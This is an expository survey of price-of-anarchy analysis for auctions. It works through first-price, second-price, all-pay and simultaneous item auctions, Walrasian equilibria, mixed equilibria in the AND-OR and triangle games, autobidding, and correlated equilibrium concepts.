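# Coarse correlated and Bayes-Nash equilibrium in price-of-anarchy bounds for auctions

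## Auctions, bidders and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of an auction is the total value that bidders get in its worst equilibrium, divided by the largest total value that any allocation could give them. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves this largest value, and a ratio of 0.63 means that an equilibrium can lose up to 37% of it. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an equilibrium. In a pure Nash equilibrium, the textbook concept, every bidder makes one fixed bid that is her best reply to the others' bids. Many auctions have no such equilibrium, so researchers prove their bounds for wider concepts. The two that matter most for auctions are coarse correlated equilibrium, which fits bidders who learn from repeated play, and Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which fits bidders who know their own values but only the probabilities of everyone else's.

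Economists have studied auctions for more than half a century, mostly by solving for an equilibrium and examining it. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017) explain in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* that when bidders differ from one another, or when the seller offers several items, the equilibria are usually too complicated to write down. Price-of-anarchy analysis, which came out of computer science, bounds the welfare of every equilibrium at once without solving for any of them. The practical stakes are largest in online advertising, where first-price auctions have become the dominant format on display exchanges (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026, *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*).

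### Values, payments and rules

Each bidder has a value for the item on sale, which is the most she would pay for it. The value is private if only she knows it. Almost all of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility, under which a bidder's payoff is her value for what she wins minus what she pays. Someone who wins an item worth 10 to her and pays 7 has utility 3, and someone who wins nothing and pays nothing has utility 0. The assumption leaves out risk aversion and budget limits. A bidder who is unsure exactly what she is buying can use its expected value. For example, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, and an agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it.

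In a sealed-bid auction, all bidders submit their bids at the same time without seeing the others' bids, and the highest bid wins. Auction formats differ in who pays and how much.

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid. A bidder who bids her full value gets zero utility even if she wins, so bidders shade their bids, offering less than the item is worth to them. How much less depends on how they expect the others to bid, which makes the format hard to analyse.

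In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid decides whether she wins but not the price she pays if she wins, so bidding her true value does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the others do.

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays her own bid. This is a reasonable model of a contest in which each entrant puts in work that she cannot get back.

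A seller with several items could let bidders name a price for every possible bundle, but 20 items already make more than a million bundles. The usual shortcut is a simultaneous item auction: the seller runs a separate auction for each item, all at the same time, and each bidder submits one sealed bid per item. If bidder *i* bids b_ij on item *j* and ends up winning the set S_i, her utility in the first-price version is

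u_i = v_i(S_i) − (the sum of b_ij over the items j in S_i),

where v_i(S_i) is her value for the whole set. The bids attach to single items while the value attaches to the set, and a good part of the difficulty of these auctions comes from that mismatch.

### Pure Nash equilibrium

In a pure Nash equilibrium, each bidder makes one fixed bid (or one fixed list of bids, if there are several items), and no bidder can raise her utility by changing her bid while the others keep theirs.

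Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, give an example of a first-price auction in which Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2, and Bob wins ties. Suppose both bid 1.40. Bob wins, pays 1.40 and has utility 0.60. A higher bid would only make him pay more, and a lower one would lose him the item. Alice has utility 0, and to win she would have to bid more than 1.40 for an item worth 1 to her. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so the pair of bids is a pure Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for every common bid from 1 to 2.

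There are no other pure equilibria. If the two bids differ, the winner can lower the winning bid slightly and still win. If both bid the same amount below 1, Alice gains by bidding slightly more. If both bid the same amount above 2, Bob pays more than the item is worth to him and would rather lose. So Bob wins in every pure equilibrium, and the seller's revenue can be anywhere between 1 and 2.

Two features of this example recur throughout the theory. The first is that Alice bids more than the item is worth to her in every equilibrium with a price above 1, which is harmless to her only because she loses. Many theorems rule out such bids by assuming no overbidding, meaning that no bidder's bids on a bundle add up to more than her value for it. Only the equilibrium at price 1 satisfies this assumption. The second feature is the role of ties. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2011), in *Non-Price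 Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods*, analyze the same auction with ties going to Alice. It then has no exact pure equilibrium, because Bob wants to outbid her by as little as possible and there is no smallest amount. They regard this as a technicality, since bids of 1 and slightly more than 1 come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. In other cases, the lack of an equilibrium is a more serious problem.

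### Welfare and the price of anarchy

Social welfare is the total value that bidders get from what they win. It also equals the bidders' utilities plus the seller's revenue, because every payment that lowers a bidder's utility raises the revenue by the same amount:

Σ (v_i(S_i) − p_i) + Σ p_i = Σ v_i(S_i),

where p_i is what bidder *i* pays. Take Alice and Bob again, with bids of 0.80 and 1.20 (not an equilibrium, just convenient numbers). Under the first-price rule Bob has utility 0.80 and the seller collects 1.20. Under the second-price rule Bob has 1.20 and the seller 0.80. Under the all-pay rule Bob has 0.80, Alice has −0.80 and the seller collects 2.00. The sum is 2 each time. Payments move money around, and only a change of winner changes the welfare: if Alice got the item, it would be 1. Proofs lean on the identity constantly. Anyone who can show that the bidders' utilities are at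 least some share of the optimal welfare minus the revenue has only to add the revenue back to get a bound on welfare.

The optimal welfare is the largest total value of any allocation, computed with full knowledge of the bidders' values. With one item, it is the highest value. For given values, the price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare. For an auction format, it is the smallest such ratio over all numbers of bidders and all possible values. When values are random, the ratio compares expected equilibrium welfare with expected optimal welfare.

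In the first-price auction between Alice and Bob, the ratio is 1 because Bob always wins. In the second-price auction, the ratio depends on the equilibrium, and the price of anarchy uses the worst one. If both bid their true values, Bob wins and pays 1, and welfare is 2. If Alice instead bids 3 and Bob bids 0, Alice wins and pays nothing. Bob could win only by bidding at least 3 and paying 3 for an item he values at 2, so neither bidder gains by changing their bid. This is also a pure Nash equilibrium, with welfare 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. If Alice's value were 0.01, the same bids would give a ratio of 0.005. Only the no-overbidding assumption rules out such equilibria, so bounds for second-price auctions usually include it.

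The idea of measuring a system by its worst equilibrium goes back to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*. Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which makes sense for someone who hopes to steer the players towards it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied how much a network loses when nobody coordinates its traffic. Suppose two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and each picks a link by tossing a fair coin. This is an equilibrium, because neither user can do better by choosing differently. They pick the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5, compared with 1 if they had coordinated. For two identical links, 3/2 is also the worst possible ratio for any number of users. The journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), dropped their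 original term, "coordination ratio", because "price of anarchy" had become standard in the literature.

Delay is minimized, so in their setting the ratio is at least 1. Welfare is maximized, and auction papers differ on whether to put the optimum or the equilibrium in the numerator. Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues (2013), in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions*, divide the optimum by the equilibrium and get e/(e−1) ≈ 1.58 for one class of bidders and 2 for another. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also write e/(e−1). Roughgarden and colleagues, like Trivedi and colleagues, divide the equilibrium by the optimum and would write the same two guarantees as 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 and 0.5. All bounds below take this second form because it directly gives the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare.

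### Values for bundles

When several items are on sale, a bidder's valuation assigns a number to each bundle. The theory assumes that the empty bundle is worth 0 and that adding items never lowers a bundle's value. Valuations are then classified by how the values of items combine, and *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) arranges the main classes in a hierarchy. The table below gives an example of each class with two items, A and B.

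| Class | Condition | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Unit-demand | A bundle is worth its best single item | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Submodular | An item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| XOS | The value is the maximum of several additive valuations | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values | 10 | 10 | 18 |
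| Complements | Some items are worth more together than apart | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The unit-demand row describes a shopper who wants a blue shirt or a red one, but not both. The complements row describes a diner who would pay 10 for a good steak alone, 10 for a great bottle of wine alone, and 40 for both. In the XOS row, the two additive valuations are (8 for A, 2 for B) and (2 for A, 8 for B). Each represents a possible plan for the items, and the bidder follows whichever plan is worth more given what she has won.

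Additive and unit-demand valuations are both submodular, and neither class contains the other. Every submodular valuation is XOS because each ordering of the items defines an additive valuation, which credits each item with the value it adds to the items before it, and the maximum of these additive valuations equals the original valuation. For the submodular row, the additive valuations are (10, 5) and (5, 10). Every XOS valuation is subadditive.

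It takes at least three items to tell submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations apart, since with two items all three conditions require only that the pair be worth no more than the sum of the items' separate values. Lehmann and colleagues consider a bidder who values any one or two of three items at 2 and all three at 3. The second item adds nothing and the third adds 1, so the valuation is not submodular. It is XOS because it is the maximum of the additive valuation that assigns 1 to every item and the three that assign 2 to one item and 0 to the others. A valuation of 2 for any one item, 3 for any two and 5 for all three is subadditive, because no bundle is worth more than the total value of its parts. It is not XOS, because an additive valuation that gives 5 to all three items must give at least 10/3 to some pair, and every pair is worth only 3.

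The papers use "complement-free" differently, with Lehmann and colleagues applying it to subadditive valuations and Roughgarden and colleagues applying it to XOS valuations.

The classes matter because bidders who bid separately on each item cannot express how they value combinations. The shopper who bids 6 on each shirt may win both and pay 12 for something worth 10 to her. The diner who bids 15 on each item may win only the wine and pay 15 for something worth 10. For simultaneous first-price auctions with mixed equilibria, in which bidders randomise, the guaranteed share of optimal welfare drops as the class grows. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the best possible guarantee is about 0.63 for submodular and XOS bidders and 0.5 for subadditive ones. With complements, Hassidim and colleagues found examples in which the share of optimal welfare achieved shrinks like one over the square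 root of the number of items.

### What a bound over equilibria presupposes

The welfare guarantee for pure Nash equilibria looks far better. Hassidim and colleagues prove that in simultaneous first-price auctions every pure Nash equilibrium has optimal welfare for any valuations, including those with complements, so the price of anarchy is 1. But as they point out, with many valuations the auction has no pure equilibrium, and the result is then vacuous.

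Even when a pure equilibrium exists, players may never reach it. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives two reasons: finding an equilibrium may be computationally intractable, and when there are several, players may fail to coordinate on the same one. For example, if Alice follows the equilibrium at 1.50 while Bob follows the one at 1, she wins, pays 1.50 for an item worth 1 to her, and half the welfare is lost. And if values are private, Bob cannot know what Alice will bid.

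A bound over equilibria is informative only if such equilibria exist and bidders can be expected to play them. Wider equilibrium concepts do better on both counts. Allowing random bids restores existence in many auctions that have no pure equilibrium, coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that bidders learn reasonably well from repeated play, and Bayes-Nash equilibrium doesn't assume that bidders know one another's values. But each concept includes the pure equilibria of auctions with known values as a special case, so the worst-case ratio can only fall or stay the same. How much of the guarantee remains has to be proved for each auction.

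## Auctions in which no pure equilibrium exists

Some auctions lack a pure equilibrium only because of the tie-breaking rule, and there are still bids from which no bidder can gain more than a cent by deviating. In other auctions, for any fixed bids, some bidder can gain a lot by changing hers. Any equilibrium must then involve random bidding, which can push welfare below the optimum.

### Ties

The first-price auction between Alice and Bob, with values 1 and 2, has no exact pure equilibrium when Alice wins ties. Unequal bids are never an equilibrium under any tie rule, so both would have to bid the same amount *x*. If *x* is above 1, Alice would rather lose, and if *x* is below 2, Bob would rather bid slightly more. Since every number is above 1 or below 2, no common bid is an equilibrium either.

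Although this auction has no pure equilibrium, it has approximate ones. Bids of 1 and 1 + ε form an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain more than ε by changing bids. As ε shrinks, the bids approach (1, 1), which Hassidim and colleagues call a limit equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium exists if the auction accepts only whole-cent bids. Suppose Alice bids 1.00 and Bob bids 1.01. If Bob drops to 1.00, he loses the tie. If Alice rises to 1.01, she wins but pays a cent more than the item is worth to her. Neither gains by changing their bid, so this is an exact pure equilibrium. Bob wins in every pure equilibrium with whole-cent bids, as he does when ties go to him.

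Even when Bob wins ties, the pure equilibrium at price 1 depends on Alice making a losing bid that she has no positive reason to make. Her bid of 1 can never earn her anything, while a slightly lower bid sometimes could. But if she bids less than 1, Bob wants to match her bid exactly, and she can then outbid him at a profit.

### All-pay auctions

When losers also pay their bids, changing the tie rule does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Consider an all-pay auction between a strong bidder, who values the item at 1, and a weak bidder, who values it at 1/2. If their bids differ by *d*, the winner can lower her bid by almost *d* and still win. The loser can overtake her by bidding slightly more than *d* extra, which gains the loser almost her value minus *d*. Together these two gains come arbitrarily close to the loser's value, which is at least 1/2, so at least one bidder can gain 1/4 or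 nearly that much. If the bids are equal, a bidder who is not certain to win can secure the item by raising her bid slightly, and the added chance of winning is worth at least 1/3 to one of the two.

Whatever the two bids are, at least one bidder can gain about 0.25 or more by changing her bid. Unlike the first-price example, this auction therefore has no pure near-equilibria. Restricting bids to whole cents does not create a pure equilibrium either, because a cent is much smaller than 0.25.

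The auction does have a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the bidders draw their bids independently at random and neither gains by changing her distribution. Every bid that a bidder uses must earn her the same expected utility, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones. This condition is enough to find the distributions, because each bidder's distribution must make the other indifferent among the bids the other uses.

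The weak bidder never bids more than 1/2, so the strong bidder can secure a utility of 1/2 by bidding 1/2. Let W(x) be the probability that the weak bidder bids at most *x*. The strong bidder earns W(x) − x from a bid of *x*, and setting this equal to 1/2 gives

W(x) = 1/2 + x, for x between 0 and 1/2.

The weak bidder thus bids 0 half the time and otherwise picks a number evenly between 0 and 1/2. Let S(x) be the same probability for the strong bidder. The weak bidder earns S(x)/2 − x from a bid of *x*, and she can always get 0 by staying out, so

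S(x) = 2x, for x between 0 and 1/2.

The strong bidder chooses a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1/2. Neither bidder gains by bidding above 1/2, because the strong bidder already wins for certain at 1/2 and the weak bidder would pay more than the item is worth to her. Neither can improve by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

When the strong bidder bids *x*, she wins with probability 1/2 + x. Her average bid is 1/4, so she wins with probability 3/4 overall. Welfare is therefore 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875, while the optimum is 1. Adding utilities and revenue gives the same total, since the strong bidder's expected utility is 0.5, the weak bidder's is 0, and the seller collects on average 0.25 from the strong bidder and 0.125 from the weak one.

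With values 1 and *v*, the same calculation gives a welfare of 1 − v/2 + v²/2, which is lowest at v = 1/2, so the example is the worst case for two bidders. Adding more weak bidders lowers welfare further. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms*, use Baye, Kovenock and de Vries's (1996) description of all equilibria of the all-pay auction to show that mixed equilibria achieve at least about 0.844 of the optimal welfare with any number of bidders. This bound is tight, because equilibria approach it when one bidder has value 1 and a growing number of others have value about 0.57. The strong bidder then wins only about 64% of the time.

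### Simultaneous first-price auctions and market prices

When several items are for sale, a Walrasian equilibrium, a long-established concept in economics, consists of a price for each item and an allocation such that every bidder gets her favourite bundle at those prices and every item with a positive price sells. Hassidim and colleagues give a short proof that the pure equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions are exactly the Walrasian equilibria, with the same prices and the same allocation.

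Given a Walrasian equilibrium with prices p_j, suppose every bidder bids p_j on every item *j*, and ties go to the bidder who holds the item in the Walrasian allocation. Then no bidder can gain by changing her bids. She could win other bundles, but she would pay at least p_j for each item in them, and she already has her favourite bundle at those prices.

Now let p_j be the highest bid on item *j* in a pure equilibrium. Suppose that some bidder prefers another bundle *T* at these prices, by a margin *g*. She could bid slightly more than p_j on each item in *T* and 0 on everything else, and so win *T* for barely more than its price. If the extra amounts add up to less than *g*, she gains, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every bidder has her favourite bundle and the prices are Walrasian.

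Full efficiency follows from a short sum. Let S_i be the bundle of bidder *i* in the Walrasian equilibrium and O_i her bundle in an optimal allocation, and write p(S) for the total price of a bundle. Since S_i is her favourite,

v_i(S_i) − p(S_i) ≥ v_i(O_i) − p(O_i).

We sum this inequality over all bidders. The bundles S_i contain every item with a positive price, so the payments on the left add up to the price of all the items, and those on the right cannot add up to more. The total value on the left is therefore at least the total value on the right, which is the optimum.

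Here a large buyer cannot gain by asking for less to push the price down, as she could in many markets, because the others' fixed bids set a list of prices that her own bids do not change.

The exact correspondence needs a tie rule that favours the right bidder, but this is again the mild problem. Under any other rule, if each bidder adds ε to her bids on the items she holds, no bidder can gain more than ε per item. Hassidim and colleagues show that limit equilibria correspond to Walrasian equilibria in the same way under every tie rule.

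Walrasian equilibria often do not exist, which is a serious limitation. They always exist if all bidders treat the items as substitutes in a strict technical sense, as unit-demand bidders do. In general, they exist exactly when allocating fractions of bundles would not raise the optimal welfare, but with complements it often would.

### The AND-OR game

The smallest example has two items and two bidders. The AND bidder values the pair at 1 and a single item at 0. The OR bidder values either item at *v*, where *v* lies between 1/2 and 1, and gains nothing from a second one. The optimal allocation gives both items to the AND bidder, for a welfare of 1.

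If Walrasian prices existed, the allocation would be optimal, so the AND bidder would hold both items and pay at most 1 in total. One of the items would then cost at most 1/2, and the OR bidder, who has nothing and values it at more than 1/2, would want to buy it. So no such prices exist, and by the correspondence the auction has no pure equilibrium under any tie rule. The test with fractions gives the same result. If the AND bidder gets half of the pair, worth 1/2, and the OR bidder gets half of each item, worth v/2 apiece, the total value is 1/2 + v, which is more than 1.

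Hassidim and colleagues found a mixed equilibrium. For v = 3/4 it works as follows. The AND bidder draws a number *y* between 0 and 1/2 and bids it on both items, where the probability that her number is at most *y* is

F(y) = 1/(3 − 4y).

In particular, she bids 0 with probability 1/3. The OR bidder tosses a coin to choose an item, bids *x* on it and 0 on the other, where *x* also lies between 0 and 1/2 and the probability that it is at most *x* is

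G(x) = x/(1 − x).

(For other values of *v*, only F changes, to (v − 1/2)/(v − y).)

The OR bidder faces the same bid on both items, so a second positive bid could only add to what she pays. If she bids *x* on one item, she wins with probability F(x) and gains 3/4 − x when she wins, so her expected payoff is 1/4 for any *x* up to 1/2. Bidding above 1/2 raises her payment without raising her chance of winning, so no bid gives her more than 1/4.

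The AND bidder could bid different amounts, *y* on the first item and *z* on the second. If the OR bidder competes for the first item, the AND bidder wins the second unopposed and pays *z*. With probability G(y) she also wins the first, paying *y* and completing a pair worth 1. Her expected payoff is G(y)(1 − y) − z, which equals y − z because G(y)(1 − y) = y. If the OR bidder competes for the second item, her expected payoff is z − y by the same reasoning. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so her expected payoff is 0 for all *y* and *z* up to 1/2, and larger bids only increase what she pays. Her equilibrium bids also earn her 0, so she has no profitable deviation.

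The AND bidder wins both items when her number is higher than the OR bidder's. Averaging over the OR bidder's bid gives

1 − ∫ F(x) G′(x) dx = 2 − 4 ln(3/2) ≈ 0.378,

with the integral running from 0 to 1/2. The OR bidder wins an item the rest of the time. Welfare is therefore 0.378 × 1 + 0.622 × 0.75 ≈ 0.845, and the auction loses about 15% of the optimum. In about 29% of plays, the AND bidder pays for one item that is useless to her without the other. That risk makes her bid 0 so often. With many items, the same game loses almost everything, which is where the inverse-square-root examples with complements come from.

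### The triangle game

Random bidding doesn't always waste value. The triangle game has three items and three bidders, each of whom values a different pair of items at 1. Any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can get her pair. Walrasian prices would have to be 0 for the leftover item, because no one has a use for it alone. Each loser would then want to buy the leftover item and one of the winner's items, unless the winner's item cost at least 1. The winner would therefore have to pay at least 2 for a pair worth 1 to her, so no Walrasian prices exist.

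In the mixed equilibrium, each bidder draws a number evenly between 0 and 1/2 and bids it on both of her items. A bidder who instead bids *y* on one and *z* on the other faces a different rival on each item. She wins them with probabilities 2y and 2z and expects

4yz − 2y² − 2z² = −2(y − z)².

This is 0 if the two bids are equal and negative otherwise, so no bidder can gain by deviating. The bidder with the highest number outbids both rivals and always gets her pair. Welfare is 1, which is optimal, and the seller receives all of it as revenue.

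### Second-price auctions without overbidding

In simultaneous second-price auctions, a pure equilibrium always exists if bidders may bid anything, because one bidder can deter the others with enormous bids, just as in a single-item auction. *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2014) follows earlier work in assuming no overbidding, to exclude these trivial equilibria. Under this assumption, it is no longer obvious that a pure equilibrium exists.

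Simultaneous second-price auctions have a pure equilibrium when bidders have XOS valuations. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira prove this with a procedure in which bidders take turns revising their bids. On her turn, a bidder treats the highest rival bid r_j on each item j as its price and picks the smallest bundle *D* that gives her the most value net of these prices. One of the additive valuations behind her XOS valuation gives exactly her value for *D*. She bids the amount it assigns to each item in *D* and 0 on every other item. She never overbids, because that additive valuation never exceeds her true value for any bundle. She also wins all of *D*, because if her bid on some item in *D* were no higher than the rival bid, she could drop the item without loss, and *D* would not be the smallest such bundle.

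Watch the sum of the winning bids over all items. Let *T* be the bundle she held before her turn and b(T) her old bids on it. After her turn the sum is

v(D) − r(D) + r(all items).

Before it, the sum was b(T) − r(T) + r(all items). Her new bundle is worth at least as much to her, net of prices, as the old one, and her old bids did not exceed its value, so

v(D) − r(D) ≥ v(T) − r(T) ≥ b(T) − r(T).

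The sum therefore never falls, and it rises whenever a bidder strictly improves. Her bids depend only on the bundle she picks, and there are finitely many bundles, so the procedure must end. It stops at a pure equilibrium, where no bidder can improve, though this may take exponentially many steps.

A pure equilibrium without overbidding always exists for XOS bidders, but Dobzinski and colleagues cite an earlier observation that subadditive bidders sometimes have none. If bidders take turns playing best replies and the process settles, it settles at such an equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (Dütting and Kesselheim, 2016) points out that with subadditive bidders the process may therefore never settle. The known welfare guarantee for these equilibria is one half for both classes, but with subadditive bidders there is sometimes no equilibrium to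 which it applies.

### Automated bidders

Advertisers who enter millions of auctions a day use software that multiplies all of their values by a single number, the pacing multiplier, and submits the results as bids. This restriction alone can leave an auction without a pure equilibrium when it would otherwise have one.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two first-price auctions and two bidders who want to maximise value minus payment. Bidder 1 values the items at 0.5 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.3. The values are additive, so if the bidders could bid on each item separately, a pure equilibrium would exist in which both bid 0.5 on the first item and 0.3 on the second, and bidder 1 wins the tie on the second.

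Suppose, for contradiction, that an equilibrium exists in which bidder 1 uses multiplier *a* and bidder 2 uses multiplier *b*, both between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 can always win the second item with a multiplier just above 0.3*b*, which leaves her about 0.7 or more. The first item is worth only 0.5 to her, so she must win the second.

Suppose bidder 1 wins the first item too. She then lowers *a* until it equals *b*, since any excess is wasted. Bidder 2, who wins nothing, can take the first item at a profit by raising *b* slightly, unless the multipliers are already 1. In that case bidder 1 earns 0 when she could earn 0.7.

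Suppose instead that bidder 2 wins the first item. She then lowers her multiplier *b* to *a*, while bidder 1 lowers *a* to 0.3*b*. Both bidders can be satisfied with their multipliers only if *a* = *b* = 0, but then bidder 1 can win both items by raising hers slightly.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists in their example, because at every pair of multipliers some bidder can gain more than 0.08. Copying the pair of items multiplies every gain by the number of copies, so the incentive to deviate does not shrink in larger markets. Where a pure equilibrium does exist, it guarantees only 0.63 of the optimum. When each bidder must use a single multiplier for all its bids, equilibria no longer correspond to Walrasian prices, and full efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

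Many advertising systems instead maximize the total value they win, subject to a return-on-investment constraint that their total payments do not exceed that value. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) studies such bidders in simultaneous second-price auctions, with multipliers of at least 1. In its example, bidder 1 values each of two goods at 1, while bidder 2 values the first at 0 and the second at 3. Bidder 1 gets the first good for free, and the value of that good lets it overpay for the second. At a price of 3, it can afford exactly half of the second good, because its total value and total payment are then both 1.5.

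Li and Tang argue that repeated play leads to this outcome. Bidder 1 moves its bid up and down around 3 and wins the second good half the time. Bidder 2 keeps bidding 3, since bidding higher risks paying more than the good is worth. No pure Nash equilibrium yields this outcome under any tie rule, because when both bid 3, bidder 2 gains by bidding slightly more and taking the whole good.

Li and Tang also present the example as a market with no pure Nash equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule, and *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) restates the general claim. The example does not support the claim. If ties go to bidder 2 and both bid exactly their values, bidder 2 wins the second good at a price of 1. Bidder 1 would have to pay 3 to take it, but both goods together are worth only 2 to bidder 1, so neither bidder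 can improve. If the auction splits tied goods evenly, the same allocation is an equilibrium once bidder 2 bids 4.50 on the second good. The example shows that the outcome Li and Tang expect from repeated play is not a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker result than non-existence.

Their remedy is to make the division of tied goods part of the equilibrium. An auto-bidding equilibrium consists of multipliers and an allocation that meet these conditions:

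- Only the highest bidders for a good receive any of it, and they pay the second-highest bid.
- The auction hands out every good completely.
- No bidder pays more in total than the value it receives.
- Every bidder whose multiplier is below a fixed cap pays exactly that value.

In the example, the multipliers are 3 and 1, and each bidder gets half of the second good. Welfare is 3 out of a possible 4. Li and Tang prove that such an equilibrium always exists. They first smooth the game by letting bidders whose bids are close to the highest share the good, and by replacing the hard constraint with a steep penalty. Each smoothed game has a pure equilibrium, and as the smoothing goes to zero, these equilibria approach one that meets all the conditions.

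The later paper *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), on auctions for advertising positions, also makes the tie-breaking rule part of the equilibrium, because in general settings whether an equilibrium exists depends on that rule.

### Why the guarantee is empty, and how mixed equilibria fill the gap

An auction without pure equilibria contributes no ratio to the pure price of anarchy. The AND-OR game with v = 3/4 has none, so the statement that all its pure equilibria have optimal welfare is vacuously true. The pure price of anarchy of 1 for simultaneous first-price auctions therefore describes only markets that have Walrasian prices, and it doesn't contradict the 0.845 that the AND-OR bidders reach in their mixed equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the price of anarchy only for equilibrium concepts that always exist.

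Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a mixed equilibrium, but his theorem doesn't cover auctions with continuous bids, because a bidder has infinitely many possible bids and her utility jumps at ties. Suppose Bob values the item at 2 in a first-price auction, and Alice bids 1 and wins ties. Bob's utility is 0 if he bids 1 and almost 1 if he bids just above it, so no bid maximizes his utility.

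Such jumps can rule out mixed equilibria too. Hassidim and colleagues recall a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins, except that picking exactly 1 loses. Whatever distribution one player uses, the other can win with near certainty by picking a number close enough to 1. In an equilibrium, both players would have to win almost all the time, which is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

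A theorem of Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, closes most of the gap for auctions by treating the rule for dividing the prize at a tie as part of the solution. The theorem covers games whose payoffs are bounded and continuous except at special points such as ties, and it allows the payoffs at those points to be any mixture of the payoffs nearby. Some sharing rule and mixed strategies then always form an equilibrium. In simultaneous first-price auctions, bids without ties determine the winners, and the payoffs near a tie are the payoffs when one or another of the tied bidders wins. Hassidim and colleagues therefore conclude that a mixed equilibrium exists under some randomised tie rule for any valuations, including those with complements.

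They suspected that the tie rule hardly matters, but could not prove that at least approximate mixed equilibria exist under every rule. The equilibria above do not depend on the tie rule, because ties in the all-pay, AND-OR and triangle games either have probability 0 or do not affect anyone's utility.

Even the auction that began this section has an exact mixed equilibrium with ties going to Alice. Bob always bids 1. Alice randomizes over bids below 1, bidding at most *x* with probability 1/(2 − *x*), so she bids 0 half the time. Bob's expected payoff from any positive bid *x* up to 1 is (2 − *x*)/(2 − *x*) = 1, and higher bids earn him less. Alice could win only by paying at least what the item is worth to her. Bob therefore always gets the item, which is the efficient outcome.

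If bids are restricted to a grid, such as whole cents up to some limit, the game is finite, and Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule.

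## From mixed Nash to coarse correlated equilibrium

In a mixed Nash equilibrium the bidders randomise independently, so knowing Alice's bid doesn't help predict Bob's. In real auctions, bids can be correlated. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that players can coordinate through bidding rings and through the platforms and AI agents to which people now delegate decisions. Bids can also become correlated without any agreement, when bidders adjust to the same past auctions.

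To cover such cases, the theory describes play by a joint distribution D over combinations of bids b. Here b_−i is the bids of everyone except bidder *i*, and u_i(b) is her utility. Each equilibrium concept requires that no bidder gain by deviating while the others' bids still follow D. The concepts differ in which distributions they allow and in what a bidder knows when she deviates.

### Definitions

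In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the bids under D are independent, and for every bidder *i* and every fixed bid a′

E[u_i(b)] ≥ E[u_i(a′, b_−i)],

where E is the average over D. Nobody recommends anything to her. She knows how the others randomise but not what they have drawn. It is enough to check fixed bids, because a random deviation earns an average of what the fixed bids in it earn, and an average never exceeds the best of them.

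Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped the requirement of independence. His players observe random events, some of them shared, and each then acts optimally given what she has observed. Looking back on the paper after fifty years, Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, explain that every outcome of this kind can also come from a mediator who draws a combination from D and privately tells each player her own part. D is a correlated equilibrium if no bidder wants to disobey after hearing her recommendation. With finitely many bids, this means that for every bidder *i*, every recommended bid *a* and every alternative a′

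Σ D(a, b_−i) · [u_i(a, b_−i) − u_i(a′, b_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' bids b_−i. Up to a positive factor, the sum is her expected gain from obeying once she has heard *a*. If bids can be any number, the condition is that no rule for turning recommended bids into other bids raises her expected utility.

The auction in which Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2 and Bob wins ties has a correlated equilibrium in which a mediator tosses a coin and tells both to bid 1 or both to bid 2. Either way they are playing a pure equilibrium, so neither gains by disobeying. If each instead chose 1 or 2 by a separate coin toss, they would not be in equilibrium, because Alice would win a quarter of the time and pay 2 for an item worth 1 to her.

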